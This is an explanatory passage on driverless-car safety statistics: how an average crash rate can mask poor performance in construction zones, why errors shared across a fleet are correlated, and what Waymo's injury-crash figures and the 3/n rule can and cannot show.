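The average crash rate, like test accuracy, can hide poor performance in a rare situation. Suppose that in 100 million miles, human drivers have 100 injury crashes and driverless cars have 18. Suppose also that 0.1% of those miles pass through freeway construction zones, where driverless cars crash 20 times as often as people do. In those 100,000 miles, people would have 0.1 crashes and driverless cars would have 2. The driverless total would rise from 18 to 20, still 80% fewer than the human total.

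A fleet's mistakes are also less independent than those of human drivers. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake. Several Waymo cars did enter the same closure. Shared software also means that one successful repair corrects every car, but until Waymo has that repair, the risk remains at each new construction site.

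The 82% figure comes from Waymo's own analysis and depends on which human drivers count as comparable. A modestly different comparison group would not eliminate so large a difference, but the figure covers injury crashes and cannot be extended to deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles would produce only about three at that rate. Even if a fleet had no deaths over that distance, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound at 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the national average. California's order stopped Waymo's service on freeways but let it continue on city streets, which is a reasonable response to both kinds of evidence.
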